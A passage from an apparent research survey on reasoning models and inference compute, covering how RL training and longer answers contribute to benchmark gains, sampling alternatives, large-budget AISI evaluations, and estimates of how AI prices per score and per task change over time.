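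The larger budget seems to account for most of the gain. The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles. Based on Land's count of what the judges added, it would have solved 120 by submitting the two most common candidates instead. The judges added about 5 percentage points for 13% of the total cost, a fairly cheap improvement to an expensive system. In one puzzle, the judges picked the only correct candidate, even though 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid and 8 on another.

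This differs from Mirzaei's results with small models, which were worse at choosing a solution than a simple count. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, and the judges read the candidates' reasoning and explained their choices instead of just returning a number. But Land ran the full system only once on each set of puzzles and didn't test spending the judges' share of the budget on more candidates instead. The paper also doesn't compare the system with repeated samples from GPT-5.2 alone at equal cost, so it's unclear how much the mixture of models and formats contributed.

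The price of such a gain can also fall quickly when a better model arrives. Poetiq's scaffold had the highest verified score of any scaffold when ARC Prize reviewed the results of 2025. By the time of Land's result, GPT-5.2 scored almost as high without a scaffold, at a sixteenth of the cost. Land expects his system's lead over its best component model to shrink in the same way.

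## Do reasoning models gain more from training or from longer answers?

In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the gain appears only when the model writes much longer answers than its predecessor. But models without reasoning training seem to make poor use of extra length, so much of the gain depends on both training and length. The distinction matters because training is a one-time cost, while longer answers add to the cost of each use.

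### How training turns reasoning into a habit

A prompt gets a model to write out its reasoning for one question, while reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that it does this unprompted. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several responses to each problem, and the program scores each response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right responses more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable.

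According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the dominant algorithm is GRPO. It takes a group of responses to the same problem, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If right responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, a group with two right responses out of eight has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right response then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

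Reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning or an extra check more common if it leads to right answers more often, so nobody has to tell the model how long to reason. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this training made Qwen2.5-32B's responses longer and more accurate. It also reports that base models, which haven't had this training, can already carry out individual steps of complex reasoning.

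*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters before and after training. On AIME problems, its average response grew from about 3,250 tokens to 6,500, and its use of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per response on average. Its accuracy on 120 problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

### The training was cheap at first

Epoch AI assumes that the first reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built on. Another rough estimate, from 2025, puts the increase at about 1%. Both are outsiders' estimates. The lower one fits Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which says that developers had until then typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training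 and $2 million on later training could use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training.

Longer answers soon use more compute than this training. For the 70-billion-parameter example model from the first section, 1% of training compute is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. If this training makes each answer 5,000 tokens longer, 90 million answers would use that much extra compute. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT received in July 2025, this would take less than an hour. Even if the training took 20% of the original compute, the extra compute for longer answers would exceed it after about 17 hours.

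These figures apply only to the first reasoning models, because developers have since increased this kind of training very quickly.

### Epoch's estimate of the gain

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the first reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, to predict a model's test score from its pre-training compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided that by the ordinary model's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o.

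Epoch AI repeated this with other OpenAI models and on the hardest level of the MATH test and Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition. It did the same for Claude. The central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

Epoch AI could also split the gain for Claude, because users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought before the answer. Epoch AI attributed the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 without extended thinking to training, and the further gain from turning on extended thinking to longer answers. The two contributed roughly equally. Because CEGs multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 each.

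The split between gains from training and gains from longer answers depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5, and that upgrade could include other improvements too. The pairing of GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, is just as uncertain, since o3 may come from GPT-4.1 instead.

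The curve is also uncertain because it rests on few models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions. Later models in a family usually have better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the curve makes compute look more effective than it is, which could make the CEG too low. Epoch AI calls its estimates "highly uncertain" but still sees fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some tests.

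The gain varies a lot by subject. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared reasoning and ordinary models across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them, including GeoBench, which asks the model to guess a photograph's location. On most of the others, reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher, but benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, as reasoning training does.

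### Holding answer length fixed

Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gain Epoch AI attributes to training therefore includes some of the effect of longer answers. Epoch AI noted this problem but did not correct for it.

A reanalysis from October 2025 made the correction using the same data and the same pairing. It plotted each version's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different thinking budgets lay close to a straight line, so each doubling in length added about the same number of points. Extending the line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers gives an estimate of what 3.7 would score at that length.

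Call Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score s and its answer length t. Let f be the line for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and T the length of its longest answers. The total gain then has two parts:

f(T) − s = [f(t) − s] + [f(T) − f(t)]

The first bracket is the gain from training at equal length, and the second is the gain from writing more.

| Test | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Total | Share from longer answers |
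|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 34 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 24 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 49 points | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH level 5 had about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so gaining the last 28 points makes each answer cost about 30 times as much.

Answers are longer even without extended thinking, which explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's even split. If 30 times the length adds 28 points on MATH level 5, then two to three times the length adds roughly 6 to 9. With the 6 points from training, that makes 12 to 15 points, or 35 to 44% of the total, which is much closer to half.

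Epoch AI also split a different unit, a compute factor, while the reanalysis split percentage points, and there is no fixed rate for converting between the two. On a simple S-shaped (logistic) curve, raising a score from 90% to 95% takes almost twice as many tenfold increases in compute as raising it from 50% to 60%.

The reanalysis has to extrapolate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average answer length, which is a weakness, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were never that short on average. On Mock AIME, where short answers score close to zero, the true trend is probably curved. With curved trend lines, longer answers still accounted for the larger share of the gain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had improvements unrelated to reasoning, the reanalysis would count them as training, and the real effect of reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller than estimated.

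### Gains that need both

The reanalysis adds training first and longer answers second. Reversing the order could give a very different result, because it would depend on how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained from answers 30 times as long, which neither analysis measures.

Suppose the older model would have gained x points on MATH level 5 from longer answers alone. If we add length first, longer answers get credit for x points and training for the other 34 − x. If the older model couldn't use the extra length, x would be 0 and training would get all 34 points. If x were 28, the order wouldn't matter. The model gains 28 − x of the points only when it has both the training and the length, so there is no uniquely correct way to split them. One compromise is to average the results of the two orders, which for x = 0 gives 20 points to training and 14 to longer answers.

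Getting the full 34-point gain requires training the model once and generating a long answer every time, regardless of how much of the gain is credited to each.

Experiments with Qwen suggest that x can be small. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the 4-billion-parameter base model reflect more by inserting "Wait" where the trained model tends to use it. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Inserting the word whenever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens lowered accuracy to 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses "Wait" nearly six times per response. The fixed rules interrupted the model whether or not it had made a mistake.

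In their results, a vote among 16 answers from the base model was right on about 17% of the problems. One answer from the trained model was right on 19%, with roughly an eighth as much text as the 16 answers combined. Two base-model answers would have taken about as much text as one trained answer, but voting between two answers is no better than picking one at random. On these problems, repeated sampling therefore recovers almost none of the gain from training when both use the same amount of text.

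Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of the trained model's behaviour the base model needed. They let the base model write, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. These tokens made up about 4% of the text, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Responses also grew to 6,200 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's. Starting each response with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

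The same small set of choices made the responses both longer and more accurate, so the two effects are hard to separate. The method doesn't save computation, since both models have to run for every token.

### A thousand examples

A model can also learn the habit from very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long chain of thought written by one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

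The researchers also controlled how long the new model reasoned. To stop it early, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning. To make it continue, they blocked that marker and added "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then checked again after the added "Wait" and found three.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
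| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With forced longer reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning brought most of the gain, but it also taught the model to write long answers, so the table doesn't separate the effect of training from that of length. The last step on AIME is a gain of only two problems out of 30. The benefit of adding "Wait" levelled off by the sixth time, and adding it too often could send the model into loops. The model without fine-tuning couldn't match the fine-tuned model even with a vote among 64 answers.

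"Wait" helped here but hurt in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The models and rules were different, but the contrast fits the idea that extra reasoning mainly helps models that have learned to use it.

An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 sample solutions correct, and training on all 59,000 available examples brought no substantial further gain. The model therefore probably learned a way of working more than new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the same experiment that the reasoning ability was "latent in pretrained weights". But the choice of examples mattered, since randomly selected ones gave much worse results. The examples also came from a stronger model, and the seven chip-hours don't include the computing used to develop that model.

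### What base models can do with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 50% would raise the chance over 256 attempts only from 92% to nearly 100%.

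The table shows Qwen2.5-7B before and during training with GRPO. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Stage | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than doubled the single-attempt score on both tests. But in 256 attempts, the model solved no more of the Omni-MATH problems than before, and with further training it solved fewer. On AIME 2024, a trained Qwen2.5-7B model solved 19 problems in up to 1,024 attempts each, and the base model solved those and four others. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find good solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways to reason.

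This doesn't make the training unnecessary, since generating 256 answers is expensive and users usually can't tell which one is right.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is right too, and reports that base models frequently reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

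Later results suggest that the conclusion holds mainly for short training on familiar kinds of problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But the paper also found that 2,000 more steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it counts as a modest improvement in reasoning.

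*KARL* (2026) trained a model for tasks that require searching for information. The trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with 16, and it solved some problems that the base model failed in all 16. This is some evidence of new ability, but 16 attempts may be too few to show what the base model can do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model was still more than 8 points ahead at 64 attempts, but its lead had vanished at 256.

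The way GRPO works is one reason to expect it to teach a model little that is new. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens on the problems where the model most needs new ways to reason, and argues that training needs some outside structure to get past them. Learning from a stronger model is one way around this. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The examples in *s1* may also have added some ability, besides drawing out what the model already had.

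### Getting the gain by sampling alone

If training mostly makes good responses more probable, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, aims to choose complete responses in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power, which strongly favours responses that were already likely under the base model.

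Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model can give only three responses. One begins with token A and has a probability of 40%, and the other two begin with token B and have a probability of 30% each. At a temperature of one quarter, the model starts with B 84% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. Power sampling starts with A 61% of the time, because A begins the most likely complete response.

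Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, mainly by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. It tries ten such rewrites before adding the next 192 tokens. For responses of 679 tokens, the model writes about 8.8 times as much text as in ordinary sampling.

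| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Longer answers can't explain much of these gains. On MATH500, GRPO added 29 points while the average response grew only from 600 to 671 tokens. But lowering the temperature gave two thirds of that gain without any training. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding unlikely tokens.

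Power sampling recovers less of the gain from reinforcement learning when the problems are harder and the comparison is stricter. Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at a fairly low temperature, 0.6. On MATH-500, it added 2 to 4 points to three base models, while reinforcement learning added about 13 to each. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it was no better overall than always picking the most likely token, and the two trained models scored 6 to 14 points higher. The long responses seem to be part of the reason, since more of them ended in repetition or without an answer.

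Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) also question the explanation. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, they show that the samplers don't come close to the intended probabilities with a realistic amount of computing. A simpler program, which regularly drops all but the most probable unfinished responses, gave largely the same gains as *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster version of the method. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the intended probabilities closely, the improvements were inconsistent.

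In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) report that their faster version of power sampling has less than a tenth of the waiting time of Karan and Du's method, and that its results match or beat a light form of GRPO. Karan and Du estimate that answering a set of questions with their original method takes about as much inference compute as one round of GRPO training on a set of the same size, if GRPO samples eight responses per question. The developer runs that training round only once, but power sampling uses the same amount of compute again for the next set of questions.

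## Can longer reasoning replace a larger training run, and does its cost fall?

Longer reasoning can make up for a smaller training run, but only within limits, and it seems to do so least well on hard tasks. The cost of using it to reach a fixed level of performance falls quickly, but the cost of getting the best results available has been rising.

### How many tokens replace a larger training run?

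In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could train a model with a tenth of the compute and get similar performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each answer. They expected this tradeoff to work only within a certain range. Outside it, longer reasoning would no longer make up for too little training, and additional training would have diminishing returns unless the model also reasoned for longer.

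An analysis that MIRI published in August 2026 compared this estimate with the scores of released models. Its author, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, grouped results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens used on a benchmark, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test, one group needed about 111,300 tokens. The group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The analysis gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match its own token counts.)

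The difference in compute is smaller because, with efficient training, the less trained model has only about a third as many parameters. In that case, it needs about 4.5 times as much compute per answer.

Whether that exchange saves computing power overall depends on how many questions people ask. Suppose the token counts are totals for the test's 198 questions, or about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. Compare the 70-billion-parameter example model from the first section with one that has about 22 billion parameters and a tenth of the training compute. The smaller model saves 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more on each question because it reasons for longer. A research group that asks a million questions uses up only 0.005% of the saving, while a service with ChatGPT's July 2025 traffic uses up all of it in about eight days.

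These groups contain models of different ages and designs, so training compute alone may not explain the gap. A cleaner comparison in the same analysis is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and generally scored higher at the same number of tokens. It uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller model, so each token takes only about 1.4 times as much computing.

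The larger model also gained more from each extra token on the harder benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller model. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more. A developer who tries to replace training with longer reasoning may therefore get the least from the extra tokens on the harder problems.

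In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens. That number has generally grown over time, while the gain per token has shown no consistent trend. But these are published results, and the testers chose how much each model could write. A low limit, or a program that handles long tasks badly, can also make scores level off.

### Testing models with larger budgets

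*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct experiment by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models were three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

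Each model had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, including both what it read and what it wrote, and could submit up to 999 answers. When its text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. In half of the attempts, feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right (or, on one benchmark, how good it was). In the other half, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

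| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Increase | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9.2 |
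| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew only 1.4-fold, so the gain per tenfold increase is almost as large as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

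On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a task lets the model search, revise, use tools or check its own work, an idea they trace partly to Snell and colleagues (2024). A model writing medical advice without tools has few ways to detect its errors. McFadyen and colleagues also acknowledge that a different scaffold, or a better grader than the small model they used, might have revealed larger gains.

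The scoring method favours large budgets. On most of the benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback but only 8.3 without it.

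Extra tokens also kept helping in cybersecurity. In the paper's results for ten models on 71 short hacking exercises, every model was still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summer 2026 post, reports that models solved about 8% of these exercises only after using at least 10 million tokens. It also describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

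This ability to use large budgets seems recent. In earlier work with the company Irregular, AISI found that models since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens on cyber tasks as evaluators normally allowed.

AISI also found that the tokens a model needs grow with the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The fitted exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long takes between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. The relationship holds even for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that the work itself requires many steps and that the models aren't just writing more than they need to. If so, a larger training run can't fully replace long answers either, because a better model still has to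 carry out the steps. However, the results vary widely around this trend, and the minimum number of tokens may fall as models improve.

### How a score depends on its budget

A score measured at one budget is one point on a curve of performance against cost. The choice of budget hardly matters on HealthBench, because the curve is almost flat beyond the usual budget. Where the curve is still rising, the choice affects how capable a model appears and how far ahead of its rivals it seems.

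AISI illustrates this with the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. On its cyber exercises, the figures were roughly:

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours |

The current frontier model outperforms the recent model at either budget. But with the large budget, the recent model can complete tasks twice as long as the frontier model can with the small one, so on these tasks, 20 times as many tokens more than made up for the difference between the models. Testing only with the small budget of 2.5 million tokens would underestimate both models and the pace of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend is about 60% steeper with the large budget.

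The measured gain from a larger budget depends as much on the starting budget as on the limit. AISI's post reports that larger budgets raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, whereas the table above shows gains of about 1 point or less. The post starts from 1 million tokens and the table starts from the highest budgets that evaluators commonly use, so most of the improvement comes at budgets below those in the table.

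An evaluator can also fix the score instead of the budget, and measure what each model spends to reach it. This is more useful to a buyer who knows what quality they need, but it gives no figure for a model that never reaches that score. Publishing the whole curve of score against spending shows both results, but the test is much more expensive.

Reports of AI progress often leave out cost. Graphs by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, show that the length of software task AI agents can complete has grown exponentially over seven years, from a few seconds of human work for GPT-2 to a few hours for recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that these graphs don't include cost. He notes that over the same period, the number of parameters in models grew by a factor of 4,000 and the number of tokens they write per task by a factor of about 100,000. If computing is estimated as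 2 × parameters × tokens, each task would take 400 million times as much. The true figure is lower because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. Computing has also become much cheaper, so the cost per task has grown less than the amount of computing.

One way to correct this is to compare a model's cost with a person's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a model's affordable time horizon as the longest task it has a better than even chance of completing for no more than a set share of the human cost. It tries shares from 1/4 down to 1/32. In its data, models succeeded less often on longer tasks, but the successes on longer tasks were more likely to be affordable.

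### Steep costs on a logarithmic chart

Charts of score against compute usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with two such charts of accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), each chart covered roughly a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy rose from around 20% to around 80% with more inference compute, and from around 33% to around 66% with more reinforcement learning.

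OpenAI left the numbers off the cost axes, but suppose the inference chart began at $1 per problem. The first 30 points of improvement would raise the cost from $1 to $10, and the next 30 would raise it from $10 to $100. The line has the same slope throughout, but each point costs about 30 cents in the first half and $3 in the second. On an ordinary axis, accuracy would rise steeply up to $10 and then much more slowly.

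Ord used the two charts to compare longer answers with more training. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases to add the same number of points. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference (two tenfold increases) therefore takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (four tenfold increases). In general, matching the gain from a k-fold increase in inference takes about k² times as much reinforcement learning.

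This estimate is very sensitive to small errors because the ratio of the slopes determines an exponent. The rounded accuracies above give gains of 33 and 60 points, so the ratio is 0.55 instead of one half, which lowers the estimate from 10,000 to about 4,300.

Epoch AI also considers the evidence thin, since the charts show only a few points and outsiders can't see many of the details that affect such trends. It cites a study in which another reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI similarly doubled its slope, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would match 100 times as much inference. But that study used far less compute than o1. Ord also checked his estimate against o3's training curve and comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI calls both broadly consistent with it.

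Even if Ord is right, scaling up reinforcement learning was a good use of compute at first. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only about 9%. Ord estimates that this helps as much as making every answer 3.2 times as long. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5 for the same benefit.

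### Does the cost last?

Ord concludes that developers will have to rely more and more on longer answers. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make use of longer answers, as the breakdown of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains in the previous section suggests. Because long answers are a running cost, he sees the shift to reasoning models as a lasting economic burden.

Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that longer answers are often a cheaper way to improve results than more reinforcement learning, provided the model can solve the task at all. It also agrees that models need many steps for the harder tasks that reinforcement learning has brought within reach. Its main objection is that the cost of any particular level of ability soon falls, for several reasons:

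- Developers can train a smaller model on the reasoning of a larger one, which is called distillation, and the smaller model is cheaper to run.
- Models can learn to reason more briefly. Anthropic cut the length of Claude's reasoning substantially between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- Better software reduces the computing needed for each token, and each generation of chips makes that computing cheaper.

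In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, almost 9 times fewer. Each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. If a complex programming job costs $50,000 when an AI system first completes it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

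Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that this will continue. Below some size, a model may be too small for difficult, varied work, however well its developer trains it. Distilled models also seem to fail more easily outside the situations they learned from, and they do particularly well on benchmarks. Prices based on benchmark scores could therefore fall faster than the price of useful work.

The two arguments concern different prices. Ord's related analysis of costs covers models that were all among the best available when they came out, so he was tracking the price of state-of-the-art performance. Epoch AI tracks the price of a given ability after better models have appeared.

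### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both prices. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest listed price per token, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score), which gives more weight to each point as scores approach 100%. With natural logarithms, the price at a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

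On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On AIME practice problems, it fell by a factor of about 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). The central estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software test, was 4.7, but it is based on only 13 prices and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for those in the bottom band. To separate the causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with openly available parameters. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep profit margins low. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a price decline of about 3-fold a year to better models and software.

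Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model on each benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold per year. On GPQA Diamond, the highest scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, so part of the apparent progress came from spending more. On the other two tests, the highest scores improved only 12 to 14% faster.

### Why estimates of the price differ

The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much as o4-mini's, yet it reached the same FrontierMath score for a third of the cost. A task can also become more expensive while tokens get cheaper, if answers get long enough.

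Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure both prices for the whole market by combining 21,024 listed prices with a scale of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models appeared. From January to July 2026, the price didn't fall.

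For the price per completed task, Zhu's answer depends on the period and the way he fits the trend:

| Period | Estimated change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

All three intervals include zero, so the price per task could have been rising or falling. The main problem is that tokens per task were measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those measurements to every earlier month, so the data can't show whether a model came to write more or less over time. The first version of the paper concluded that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu withdrew that result in a revision.

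The table compares the main estimates. One is by Emberson and Roodman (2026), who searched across models, reasoning settings and token budgets for the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance. Zhu reports their estimate, and Epoch AI used it in a September 2026 article on the falling price of AI.

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token at constant ability, across all listed models | 1.7× |
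| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed benchmark score, from the best-value models | 5–10× |
| Emberson and Roodman | A fixed level of performance, by the cheapest route | 13× |
| MIRI | A fixed score on a combined index of benchmarks | 73× (median) |

The estimates vary partly because they measure different prices. Zhu includes models that few careful buyers would choose and misses savings from shorter answers. The others follow the cheapest model that is good enough. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models instead of only the best-value ones, their estimate for GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3 to 3.8.

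The highest figure is the least stable. A weighted average of the same data gives a 32,000-fold fall per year, mainly because o1's extremely high price at release distorts one of the trends. Without that trend, the average is 27-fold. Zhu's prices per task can't settle the matter, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identify as the cheapest at some level of performance.

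### Falling prices and rising bills

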